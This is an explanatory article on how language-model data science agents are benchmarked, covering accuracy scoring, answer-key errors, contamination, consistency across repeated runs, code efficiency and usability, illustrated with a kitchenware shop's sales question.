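# Evaluating language models on open-ended data science: accuracy, consistency, code efficiency and usability

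## Data science tasks and how language models are scored on them

Data science turns data into something people can use to make decisions. It starts with finding the right records and usually ends with a report. Since at least 2022, researchers have been testing how much of that work language models can do. A language model is a program that generates text, including code, from patterns in a very large body of training text. A data science agent is a language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs code on data, reads the output and continues until it reports a result. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 such systems. All are meant to let a user state a goal in ordinary language and leave the code, charts and write-up to the agent.

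Researchers measure how well agents do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. The usual rule is accuracy, the share of tasks on which the output passes as correct. Accuracy is easy to compute and compare between models, but how useful it is to an analyst depends on the task, and colleagues often give analysts vague tasks.

### One request and two good answers

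Suppose the marketing manager of an online kitchenware shop asks an analyst why repeat purchases fell last spring. The analyst gives the question and the shop's files to an agent.

The agent will probably work in a notebook, a document that holds code, its output and written comments in sequence. The code runs in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off so that the code cannot affect anything outside it. *DSGym* (2026), a framework for training and testing agents, has a typical design. Each agent works in its own isolated container, can read the datasets but not change them, and writes its files to a separate workspace.

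First the agent selects the data, which here means the order records, the customer list and perhaps the returns. Then it cleans them. It must remove cancelled orders and the web team's test orders. Some customers have two accounts, and if the agent joins the orders to a customer list in which those people appear twice, it will count their orders twice, with no error message. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, call this a silent failure, meaning that the agent finishes normally but the result is wrong. After cleaning the data, the agent analyses them, draws the charts and writes the report.

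The agent cannot tell from this sequence what the manager meant. A repeat purchase could be any order from someone who has bought before, or only a second order within 90 days of the first. The shop also sells to cafés on trade accounts, and the manager may or may not care about them. "Last spring" could mean March to May or the weeks around Easter, and the fall could be measured from the winter or from the spring before. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about the phrase "regional performance", which has several valid readings that all produce working code but lead to different results. They add that current agents tend to choose the most likely reading and carry on when they could stop and ask. A task is underspecified if its wording leaves out choices that affect the result, and some benchmark makers now write underspecified tasks on purpose.

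Two competent analysts might handle the request differently. One counts every order from a returning customer between March and May, including trade accounts. The count fell 15%, from 12,000 the spring before to 10,200. Household orders barely changed (9,000 to 9,100), while trade orders fell from 3,000 to 1,100. She concludes that the shop lost its café customers.

The other leaves out the trade accounts, because the manager's team markets only to households. He finds that the share of first-time spring buyers who came back within 90 days fell from 24% to 21%. First-time buyers had risen from 5,000 to 8,000, and the extra 3,000 had all used a discount code. Only 16% of those 3,000 came back, while the share among the rest was still 24%. He concludes that the discount brought in people who bought once and left.

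Both analysts are right about the data, but their answers would lead the manager to do quite different things. Each analysis is defensible, meaning that a competent expert would accept its choices, even one who would have chosen differently. The request is also open-ended, which means it has several acceptable methods or conclusions and no single correct output. Defining every term in advance would help, but the order files still might not show why the cafés left.

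### Three ways of scoring accuracy

Most benchmarks avoid this problem by setting tasks whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists three usual methods: tests on the code, checks on a final answer, and the metrics used in prediction competitions.

A unit test runs a piece of code on a small input and compares the output with the expected one. For the shop, the input might be a table of five orders, three of them from returning customers, and the code passes if it returns 3. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022), released in November 2022, is the historical example. It turned 451 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, into 1,000 problems on seven Python libraries. The model is given a question and some surrounding code, and fills in the missing part. The average reference solution is 3.6 lines long,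 and the average problem has 1.6 test cases.

Five of the researchers spent about 1,200 hours on DS-1000, part of it rewriting problems to remove the kind of vagueness found in the manager's request and make them specific enough to test. They also worried about contamination, the presence of a benchmark's answers in a model's training material. OpenAI's Codex-002 scored 72.5% on 20 problems from a widely copied set of exercises, but 23.6% after the researchers changed what the problems required without making them harder. They therefore altered more than half of the problems in DS-1000. Codex-002 scored 43.3% on the finished benchmark, the highest of the models they tested.

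DS-1000 is still in use four years later, for instance as part of *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for research agents. Scores have roughly doubled. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) reports results from the AstaBench leaderboard of 20 November 2026. The top agent, which Borthwick's system evolved specifically for this task, solves 87.3% of the DS-1000 problems, and the best general-purpose agent solves 84.9%.

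Newer benchmarks require longer programs. In *DSCodeBench*, Ouyang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that DS-1000's solutions are too short to resemble real work and its tests too few to catch mistakes. Their own 1,000 problems come from code on GitHub and average 22.5 lines of solution code and 200 tests each. GPT-4o, the best model they tried, solved 20.2% at the first attempt. However, when Lai and colleagues inspected by hand the Codex-002 solutions that passed DS-1000's tests, only 1.8% were wrong. That figure covers one model from 2022, and later models may fail in ways that one or two tests miss. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) has 344 tasks, which average 113.6 lines of solution code and nearly 500 megabytes of data.

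The second method checks only the final answer, not the code. In DABstep, a benchmark of more than 450 questions from real industry workloads, a number is accepted if it is within a set tolerance of the reference answer, which the benchmark's makers treat as correct. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) lists this rule among those of about two dozen benchmarks. When answers are in words, a second language model can judge whether they mean the same as the reference, as in *DSBench* (2024), which uses this method for financial analysis questions.

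A benchmark maker would have to rewrite the manager's request in this form as something like "By what percentage did orders from returning customers, trade accounts included, fall between March–May of the previous year and March–May of this year?" The reference answer is 15.0, and anything from 14.9 to 15.1 passes. This is a fair test of selecting, cleaning and counting data, but the benchmark maker has already made every choice on which the two analysts differed and has dropped the question of why orders fell.

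The third method applies to predictive models. The shop might want to know which of its new customers will order again, and since some of them later did, a grader can hold back those outcomes and compare the predictions with them. The difficulty is that prediction tasks use different metrics on different scales, so their raw scores cannot go into one average. *DSBench* has 74 modelling tasks from the competition site Kaggle, and solves this by placing each score between a baseline and the best known result:

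RPG = (1/N) Σ max( (pᵢ − bᵢ) / (gᵢ − bᵢ), 0 )

Here N is the number of competitions, pᵢ is the agent's score in competition i, bᵢ is the baseline's score and gᵢ is the highest score. If a simple baseline scores 0.60, the best known model 0.80 and the agent's model 0.75, the agent gets 0.75 for that task because it has covered three quarters of the distance between the baseline and the best model. An agent that does worse than the baseline gets zero. RPG stands for "Relative Performance Gap", which is confusing because a higher value is better. The best agent in 2024 averaged 34.74%. This method lets the agent build its model however it likes, while the other two give it less freedom. It doesn't test whether the agent could explain a fall in sales.

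### Consistency, code efficiency and usability

Suppose the analyst gives the agent the manager's question on Monday and again on Tuesday, with the same files and the same settings. Each attempt, from the prompt to the final output, is one run. Consistency is how similar the outcomes of such runs are. If Monday's report blames the cafés and Tuesday's blames the discount code, consistency is low, even though each report might be defensible. High consistency is no guarantee of quality either: an agent that forgets to remove cancelled orders every single time is perfectly consistent. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, put each question to a model 100 times under identical settings. They compared their benchmark with nine earlier ones and found no analysis of consistency in any of them. (Where researchers do repeat runs, they often report pass@k or pass^k, the chance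 that at least one of k runs succeeds and the chance that all k do.)

Code efficiency is how fast the agent's code runs and how little memory it uses. Suppose the shop has four million order records. One script goes through them customer by customer and takes twenty minutes; another groups them in a single operation and takes a few seconds. Both print "15%", so a check on the final answer scores them equally. Lai and colleagues noticed this problem early. About a fifth of the DS-1000 problems have an extra rule about which functions or keywords the code must contain or avoid, and some of these rules exclude slow loops. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) measures speed directly, on 1,000 problems and 16 models, and the models that lead on correctness are not the ones that lead on efficiency.

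Code efficiency is different from agent cost, which is the tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), money, steps and time that the model uses to produce the analysis. The 87.3% entry on DS-1000 cost about five cents per problem. That figure doesn't measure how fast its code runs, and a cheap run can produce a slow script that the shop then uses every week.

Usability is how easily an analyst can run, understand, check, correct and use what the model produced. The analyst in the example has to defend the report to the manager. If the 90-day limit is set in one labelled line at the top of the notebook, she can change it to 60 and run everything again. If the agent never states the limit, she may not notice which question it answered. Some aspects of usability can be checked automatically. For example, Ni and colleagues record whether the code runs in a different environment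 from the one that produced it. Other aspects need human judgment, so Sun and colleagues let users submit their own data, compare two complete analyses without knowing which models wrote them, and vote. Over four months they collected 2,038 votes from 779 users. The most common reason voters gave was that the winning analysis was more complete, which an answer key containing a single number can't measure.

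### Which parts of the work the tests reach

*Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) surveys existing evaluation tools and identifies which of 16 data science activities each one covers. Some activities are goal-oriented, such as preparing data for a known purpose, some are exploratory, such as looking for questions the data could answer, and the rest concern data management. The survey's tables contain 34 tools, 15 for assistants that respond to a fixed prompt and 19 for agents, and their coverage of the activities is very uneven.

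| Activity | In the manager's request | Tools that require or grade it (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Data understanding | Seeing what the order files hold and where they are faulty | 30 |
| Data preparation | Removing cancelled orders, joining orders to customers | 24 |
| Modelling | Predicting who will order again | 23 |
| Business understanding | Finding out what the manager means and what she has to decide | 4 |
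| Data acquisition | Getting records that the shop lacks, such as a survey of the cafés that left | 0 |

Even these counts somewhat overstate what the benchmarks grade, because a task can require an activity that isn't scored. For example, InsightBench is one of the four benchmarks that involve business understanding. It gives agents a loose goal and a dataset, but grades only the insights they report at the end.

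Even fewer tools, only four of the 34, test any exchange between a model and a user. In the three for agents (BiasBenchmark, Tapilot-Crossing and IDA-Bench), another language model plays the user. The fourth, CoSQL, tests assistants that query databases. It draws on conversations with real people, but the grader scores one reply at a time. On the other 30 tools, an agent would gain nothing by asking the manager, "Do you want the trade accounts in this?", even though asking may well be the most useful thing it could do.

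Testini and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty: exploratory work has no fixed right answer to score against, and understanding a business or acquiring data requires interacting with the world outside the files. Agents have a similar gap. Rahman and colleagues found that most of the 45 systems they surveyed concentrate on exploratory analysis, charts and modelling and neglect business understanding. Neither survey tests whether developers build what benchmarks reward, and both gaps could come from the same difficulty.

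Later evaluations cover some of these gaps. *DSAgentBench* (2026) includes data acquisition in tasks that agents carry out across several programs on a real operating system, and even the strongest agents rarely succeed. Sun and colleagues collected votes from real users with real questions, though these users mostly judged finished work.

Researchers disagree about what a benchmark should measure. Some think it should score only one checkable answer. Others think it should also measure consistency across repeated runs, the efficiency of the code, usability to the analyst, or the quality of the reasoning, code and report, judged against a list of criteria.

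## The case for scoring one checkable answer

Scoring only checkable answers, which a program can mark right or wrong, has large practical advantages. The program costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result for the same answer every time, and applies one rule to every model. The length of a report and the confidence of its prose don't affect the score.

Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues (2025) make this case in *DABstep*, a benchmark that the payments company Adyen and the AI platform Hugging Face built from questions Adyen's analysts had worked on. The researchers accept that many useful analyses end in a report or a recommendation. They left those out because grading them usually takes an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output), which adds cost and possible bias.

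There is some evidence for this worry. In *InfiAgent-DABench*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade answers to open-ended data questions, and its grades matched those of human experts only 67% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer judges may well do better. But anyone comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026 would still want a grader that hadn't changed in between.

A fixed grader also makes controlled experiments easier. *DataSpace* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, MiMo-V2.5, in five harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). Accuracy ranged from 30.98% to 46.34%. The same program scored every run, so none of that gap came from the grading.

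Perhaps the biggest advantage is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Every attempt must be scored, which a program can do easily but which would be very expensive to pay a panel of analysts to do. *DARE-bench* has 6,300 tasks derived from Kaggle, all with answers that a program can verify. They test predictive modelling and whether a model follows instructions about how to do the work. Reinforcement learning on the training tasks raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, more than eightfold. Fine-tuning on worked examples multiplied the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-32B by 1.83. Multiples like these depend heavily on the starting point, since eight times 4% is only 32%. In *DSGym*, a model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on standard analysis benchmarks after training on 2,000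 examples that the researchers had verified by running the code. Both results show that models can learn to get checkable answers right, but not whether the same training helps with a request like the marketing manager's.

### From a loose question to one answer

Hu and colleagues developed a way to make open-ended questions checkable. They collected data files from GitHub and had GPT-4 write open-ended questions about them. For a file of national statistics, one such question might be "Which countries had unusual incomes in 1982?" It has several good answers because "unusual" can mean different things.

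GPT-4 then added constraints to fix the method and specified a format for the answer. *CIPHER* (2026), a study of data science agents, quotes one such question. It asks which countries' GDP per person in 1982 was an outlier by the interquartile-range method with a threshold of 1.5. This method takes the range that holds the middle half of the countries and flags any country more than 1.5 times the width of that range above or below it. The constraint rules out other common methods, such as three standard deviations from the mean, which could give a different list. The agent must write its result as "@outlier_countries[list]", so a short program can find the list in the response and compare it with the reference answer.

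To get the reference answers, Hu and colleagues ran each question through OpenAI's data analysis tool three times and kept the answer only if all three attempts agreed. Experts then checked the files, questions and answers, and 85% of the items passed every check. The experts judged 93% of the answers correct, so a tool can evidently make the same mistake three times. The public part of the benchmark has 257 questions on 52 files.

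DABstep's questions started out closer to this form. Each one comes with data files, documentation and guidance on the answer's format, such as two decimals for a fee. The scoring program first converts the agent's answer and the reference answer to lower case and trims the spaces. If both are numbers, it drops currency signs and thousands separators and allows a small difference. If both are lists, it compares the items, normally ignoring their order. Otherwise it compares the answers as text and accepts a similarity above 0.95, which lets small typos through. Egg and colleagues tested the program on 75 answers that two people had also marked, and it agreed with their final verdict on every one. This is good evidence that the program applies the reference answers correctly, but it can't show that those answers are right.

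Code can be checked in much the same way. For DSCodeBench, Ouyang and colleagues built solutions and tests from existing code that used ten Python libraries, and wrote matching problem descriptions, with manual editing throughout. Because they started from working code, every problem has a solution to test against. Scores can depend heavily on the version of the benchmark. GPT-4o's score rose from 20.2% in the 2025 version of the paper to 39.2% in the version published in March 2026.

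### How a correct analysis can fail

Suppose a benchmark maker asks for the average value of a returning customer's order at the kitchenware shop last spring, in euros, rounded to two decimals. The 10,200 orders were worth €439,100 in total. The exact average is 43.0490…, so the reference answer is 43.05. Five agents all select the right orders and divide correctly, but they write the result differently. Egg and colleagues describe the permitted difference as 0.0001 in their text and as 0.01 in their pseudocode, and the choice matters:

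| Agent's answer | Verdict at 0.0001 | Verdict at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 43.05 | right | right |
| €43.05 | right | right |
| 43.049 | wrong | right |
| 43 | wrong | wrong |
| The average order was worth €43.05. | wrong | wrong |

The last answer fails because it is a sentence, so the program compares it with "43.05" as text and finds little similarity. Egg and colleagues saw a fair number of such errors, including chatty answers, wrong rounding and lists with the wrong separators.

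These verdicts are defensible when the instructions match the reference answer. The question asked for two decimals, and an analyst who ignores instructions causes trouble for whoever uses the result next. But DSGym reviewed the questions in InfiAgent-DABench and found some whose rounding instructions did not match the reference answers, so an agent that followed the instructions could be marked wrong.

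Formatting can account for a large share of the errors. DataSpace requires a complete table, and a missing or extra column makes the whole answer wrong. Li and colleagues examined 136 failures of Grok 4.5, the best model they tested. In 60 of them, the agent had the result it needed but added or left out columns in the final table. Grok 4.5 solved 272 of the 410 tasks (66.34%), and would have scored about 81% if all 60 had counted as correct. That is an upper limit because a table with a missing column is incomplete, though an extra column would matter little to most analysts.

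Looser rules have the opposite problem and can accept wrong answers. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) introduces the Data Agent Benchmark, which is separate from DABstep and has a custom scoring script for each question. If the answer is a list of book titles, the agent's response must include every correct title, but there is no penalty for extra ones. Taken literally, this rule would pass an agent that listed every book in the database.

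### The KDD Cup and other scores from 2026

DataSpace was the official benchmark for the data-agent contest at the 2026 KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining competition. An agent gets a question and a folder of about 20 files, most of them irrelevant. The files can include spreadsheets, databases, long PDFs and videos, in Chinese, English or both. The agent answers with a table, which a program compares with a reference table. The program ignores column names, and it ignores row order unless the question asks for a ranking.

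Li and colleagues tested six models released between April and July 2026 with the same simple agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.63%, close to Grok 4.5, and the weakest model scored 28.54%. All six models solved the same 56 tasks, and 76 other tasks were not solved by any model. Every model scored between 9.7 and 19.8 percentage points lower on tasks that required joining tables.

*A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the organisers' study of the ten highest-ranked teams' code. All ten systems turned documents and videos into structured data before calculating anything, and nine limited the number of attempts at repairing an error. The runner-up's system kept generating answers until four matched, up to a limit of ten attempts. The organisers warn against relying too much on such agreement, because attempts that share extracted data also share its errors.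 The winning system chose which tables to use by voting. In five of 33 sampled tasks, it left out a table that was on the reference list, and in two of those five, the missing table had received no votes in five rounds.

Scores on DABstep have risen a great deal since early 2025, when the best model, o4-mini, got 14.55% of the hard questions right. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.5 with and without a second program that tracks intermediate results and flags any that are no longer valid. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) gives the top of the validated leaderboard, whose entries Adyen and Hugging Face have checked.

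| System | Hard questions answered correctly | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, early 2025 | 14.55% | Egg and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.77% | Liao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 with the tracking program | 43.65% | Liao and colleagues |
| Second on the validated leaderboard | 87.57% | Ye |
| First on the validated leaderboard | 89.95% | Ye |

Some systems outside the validated list do even better. Ye cites one from the database company MotherDuck that answered 418 of 419 questions.

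The jump from about 40% to about 90% comes more from preparation than from better models. Most of the hard questions concern payment fees, and agents can easily misread the fee rules. A blank field means a rule applies to every value, but an agent may think the value is unknown. Ye wrote the rules up as documentation that an agent could look up one item at a time. With this documentation, four models answered between 55.1% and 77.4% of the hard questions correctly, by Ye's own grading. Those scores were 26 to 36 percentage points higher than with the same tools but no documentation text. On hard questions outside the documented area, the documentation gave no detectable advantage over pasting the same knowledge into the prompt.

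DABstep also rewards preparation because its questions repeat. Egg and colleagues made its 378 hard questions from 23 core ones by changing the merchant, the month or a threshold. Someone who writes a correct function for each core question has solved nearly everything. According to Ye, the leading system's makers tested such functions against the benchmark's reference answers, which the rules allow. Ye also recovered 59 of the hidden answers from public sources, so contamination is a risk. By August 2026, Adyen had closed the validated list on its *DABstep Leaderboard* to new entries and announced a second version of the benchmark.

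The Data Agent Benchmark shows a similar gap. Its reference agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, scores 55.51%, while *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (September 2026) reports 94.67% for a system that first learns how records in different databases correspond.

All this limits how well checkable scores can be compared between models. GPT-5.5 got 59.72% of DABstep's easy questions right in Liao and colleagues' test, while o4-mini scored 76.39% a year earlier. The two teams used different agents, and it seems unlikely that the newer model is worse at simple questions. Answers can be marked right or wrong by the same standard in both tests, but the scores are a fair comparison of the models only if everything else in the setup is the same.

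### Errors in the answer keys

Automatic scoring can only be as accurate as the answer key, and some keys contain errors. The most thorough audit covers text-to-SQL benchmarks, in which a model turns a question into a database query written in SQL. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent flag suspicious items and SQL experts decide which ones were wrong. They found errors in 52.8% of the items in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 items in Spider 2.0-Snow whose answers were public.

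Some of these errors are plain mistakes in the reference query. For a question about the weather within five kilometres of a point, the query swaps latitude and longitude. For another about pupils in grades 1 through 12, it also counts kindergarten. A model that answers either question correctly may well be marked wrong. Jin and colleagues also count ambiguous questions as errors, so not every item in their total has a wrong reference answer.

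To see how much this matters, they corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 agents. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. Others moved by up to nine places. The sample's rankings before and after correction correlated only weakly (0.32), although the ranking before correction had closely matched the one on the full, uncorrected set (0.85). With only 100 questions, agents with similar scores could swap places by chance, but these shifts are too large for the old leaderboard to be a reliable guide to choosing an agent.

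Errors in a benchmark don't always affect scores so much. *D3-Gym* (2026) corrected ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis tasks, by revising the instructions for nine tasks and the reference programs or results for three more. Most scores changed by only one or two tasks.

If evaluators find an error in the answer key, they can fix it and have a program re-mark every stored answer in seconds. They can also prevent many errors. For DataSpace, two experts independently solved each task before seeing the reference answer, and the task was kept only if they agreed on the answer and the scoring rules. This takes a lot of expert time, so checkable answers save work in marking but not in writing a reliable key.

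### Wrong methods, luck and missing questions

Even with a perfect answer key, an agent can get the right number by a wrong method. Suppose the benchmark asks by what percentage the shop's orders from returning customers fell, and the agent fails to remove cancelled orders. If cancellations add 5% to the count in both springs, the agent compares 12,600 orders with 10,710 and correctly reports a fall of 15%. The same script will report a wrong percentage if the cancellation rate changes between the periods it compares.

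An agent may not need the data to answer a benchmark's questions correctly. DSGym tested models on three benchmarks without giving them the data files. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on InfiAgent-DABench, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. The models must have answered many of the questions from memory, general knowledge or guesswork.

Benchmark makers can make a bad method less likely to pass. DSGym drops any question that at least three of five models can answer without the files. DABstep's repeated questions also help, since a wrong method that happens to work for September will often fail for July. In the shop's case, the benchmark maker could ask for the same percentage in a year with more cancellations. Even with these changes, the analyst can't tell from the score which method the agent used.

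Lucky answers can inflate a model's score, but their effect can be estimated and reduced. *DSBench* has 466 analysis questions from a spreadsheet competition, and about 70% of them are multiple choice. Based on the number of options, random guessing would get roughly 14% of all the questions right, a meaningful share of the best agent's 2024 score of 34.12%. A model can also succeed once on a question that it usually fails. The leaderboard of the Data Agent Benchmark, run by the UC Berkeley EPIC Data Lab and a company partner, therefore requires at least five runs on each of its 54 questions and averages the results.

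Averaging gives a fairer score but hides how the failures are spread across questions. The leading system described above succeeded in 258 of 270 runs. The 12 failures could be one bad run on each of 12 questions, or four bad runs on each of three. The difference matters to an analyst because in the second case the system can hardly be trusted on three kinds of question.

The most serious objection to scoring one checkable answer is that it excludes questions that don't have one. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) uses a prompt to reject questions that are vague, approximate or open to more than one reading, as well as doubtful cases. Hu and colleagues removed charts from their list of topics because they assumed that a question about a chart could hardly have a single answer. Both decisions are sensible if the aim is a reliable score, but together they remove much of what the marketing manager would ask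 for.

*AutoSciBench* (2026), a system that generates benchmarks automatically, is less strict. It keeps a question whose method isn't spelled out, as long as the question and the data imply one most accurate way of solving it. If the shop's files contained a note that "customer" always includes trade accounts, for example, the agent would have to find and apply it. This tests some of the judgment that fixed constraints make unnecessary. The manager's question would still be excluded, because her files support at least two good analyses with different results.

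### Splitting open work into checkable parts

Defenders of checkable answers can reply that even an open-ended report contains many claims that a program could verify. For example, one of the two analysts wrote that trade orders fell from 3,000 to 1,100. The other wrote that 16% of the first-time buyers with a discount code came back within 90 days. Anyone with the order files can recompute these figures, and both analysts could be right.

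*DataPraxis* (2026), a system for producing analytics tasks, grades each task with a rubric. An agent checks every criterion in the rubric by recomputing the relevant result from the data, and agreement between several attempts doesn't count as proof. The agent then labels the criterion as verified, refuted, over-specified or, if the data can't settle the matter, unverifiable. Unverifiable criteria can stay in the rubric, so the designers evidently didn't think recomputation could cover everything worth grading.

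Splitting an answer into parts works well for facts and calculations, but the parts are rarely independent. If an agent forgets to account for cancelled orders at the start, every later count will be wrong, and a grader that checks ten counts will penalize that one mistake ten times. Liao and colleagues studied long analyses in which later steps build on earlier ones, and found considerably more errors after a wrong step than after a right one. A grader could locate the original mistake by recomputing each step from the agent's own previous result, but it would then give credit for correct arithmetic on the wrong data.

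A model that does well on the checkable parts of data science may still do poorly on the rest. *DAComp* (Lei et al., 2026) tests data engineering and open-ended analysis separately. The models tested succeeded on fewer than 20% of the engineering tasks and had an average score below 40% on the analysis tasks. These figures are on different scales, so they don't show which kind of work is harder, but Lei et al. conclude that the two rely on distinct capabilities.

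Splitting also fails to evaluate the choices an analyst makes before calculating anything. Every number in both analysts' reports would pass a check, but the check would not show whether the manager needed to hear about the cafés or the discount code, or whether a report that mentioned only one had left out something she should know.

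## The case for measuring consistency across repeated runs

Suppose the answer key is perfect, and an agent correctly reports that the kitchenware shop's orders from returning customers fell 15%. The next morning, the analyst gives it the same request and it reports 11%. The first score was right, but it came from a sample of one run and described only one of the results the agent could have produced.

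A language model's output varies between runs partly because the software normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model gives to every candidate. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Output can vary even at temperature zero, where the software should always pick the likeliest token and the model should repeat itself exactly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at normal settings. Tiny rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic, which depend on the hardware and on how requests are batched, can change which token is picked.

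An agent builds on every token it has written, so small differences grow. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words for its next step. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the problem. In the shop's case, the runs might split when one happens to print the customer list before joining it to the orders. The agent may then notice that some customers appear twice, whereas an agent that skips this step counts their orders twice.

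### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The two usual summaries of repeated runs are pass@k, for at least one success in k runs, and pass^k, for k successes out of k. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) is about 99.97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is about 33%. Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful run, as a unit test can for code, but the analyst usually has no such test. If the shop schedules the agent's report every Monday, pass^5 is the chance that five reports in a row are right.

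Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures from the runs they have. If a model succeeds in eight of ten runs on a task, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in 28 of these pairs, which gives a pass^2 of 62%, and at least one succeeds in 44, which gives a pass@2 of 98%. The evaluators then average each measure over all the tasks.

Pass^k also depends on how failures are spread across questions. For the leading system on the Data Agent Benchmark, pass^5 would be 78% if its 12 failed runs fell on 12 different questions, and 94% if they fell on three.

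Agents tend to solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one agent, DeepSWE-preview, that solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, its pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) would have been 88% and its pass^5 (success in all five) about 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The difference between them means that five runs would include both successes and failures on about 37% of the tasks.

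### One hundred runs per question

Ni and colleagues measured this kind of variation on data science tasks. Their benchmark, DS-QA, has 100 questions from undergraduate courses at the University of Edinburgh, covering 16 datasets and three levels of difficulty. An easy question might be how many tourist attractions a file contains, while a hard one needs strong reasoning and complicated calculations. They analysed 41 of the questions, chosen to cover every type of task, with 100 runs per question. They call this a Monte Carlo protocol, after the statistical practice of studying a random process by repeating it many times.

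They measured each response in three layers:

- general properties: the length of the response, the ratio of input to output length, the running time and the similarity of the wording between runs
- basic results: whether the run finished, whether the answer matched the reference answer and whether the code ran in a different environment
- criteria for each type of task, usually five yes-or-no items, such as whether the response to a regression question reported p-values.

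The main score comes from the second layer. A run gets one point for finishing and one for a correct answer. Code gets two points if it runs elsewhere and solves the problem, one if it exists but doesn't run directly, and none if there is no code. The researchers halve the code points before adding them to the others, so the total ranges from 0 to 3. A run that found the shop's 15% with code that works only in the agent's own sandbox would get 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The code scale has no obvious place for a script that runs without errors but gives a wrong answer, the kind of silent failure an analyst has most reason to fear.

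Instability is the standard deviation of a question's scores over its N runs:

Instability = √( Σ (scoreᵢ − mean score)² / N )

If all 100 runs score 3, instability is 0. If 50 score 3 and 50 score 0, it is 1.5, the highest possible value. Ni and colleagues rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1 and treat anything above 0.3 as significant instability. They don't give the rescaling formula. If they divide by 1.5, the threshold is strict, because 97 runs scoring 3 and three scoring 0 would exceed it.

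For GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, instability rose with difficulty in every type of task except model evaluation. In data pre-processing, it rose from 0 for easy questions to 0.66 for medium and 0.81 for hard ones. It reached 0.99 for medium visualisation questions and 1.00 for hard questions on supervised learning (fitting models to known outcomes). The researchers compare a single run on these questions to a coin toss between a correct answer and a failure. This comparison holds if the rescaling divides by 1.5, but if it divides by the highest value observed, 1.00 would mean only that this group was the least stable. The paper's abstract names visualisation and supervised learning as the tasks that vary most, but its conclusion names visualisation and hypothesis testing, which had only a handful of questions.

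One hard question requires the model to run principal component analysis (PCA) on all suitable variables and to discuss whether to scale them first, which would make variables with different units comparable. PCA replaces many columns of data with a few new ones that keep as much of the variation as possible.

| Criterion | Share of 100 runs that met it |
|---|---|
| Recognised the need for scaling | 99% |
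| Chose suitable variables | 98% |
| Supported the number of components with a chart | 53% |
| Explained how much variation the components keep | 26% |
| Justified the number of components | 16% |

The average score is 2.92 out of 5. The model nearly always handled the two things the question mentioned, and lost its marks on three things that a good statistics student would add unprompted. Ni and colleagues suggest naming such criteria in the prompt, which would probably raise the score. The chart is the clearest inconsistency, because a user who runs the question once has about an even chance of getting one.

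In the hypothesis-testing example, the model chose the right test in all 100 runs but got the test's numbers right in only 72 of them. Checking only the choice of test would have made the model look perfectly consistent.

The experiments ran from March to June 2025 on four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. All four now have successors. Ni and colleagues don't claim that their instability results apply to newer models, but anyone can reuse their protocol.

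### Consistency as part of reliability

More recently, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Neither is a data science benchmark, so the results are only indirect evidence about analysts' work.

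The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness: whether it still performs well when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user phrases the request differently
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and is higher for the tasks it gets right
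- safety: how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

Their overall reliability score averages the first three. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

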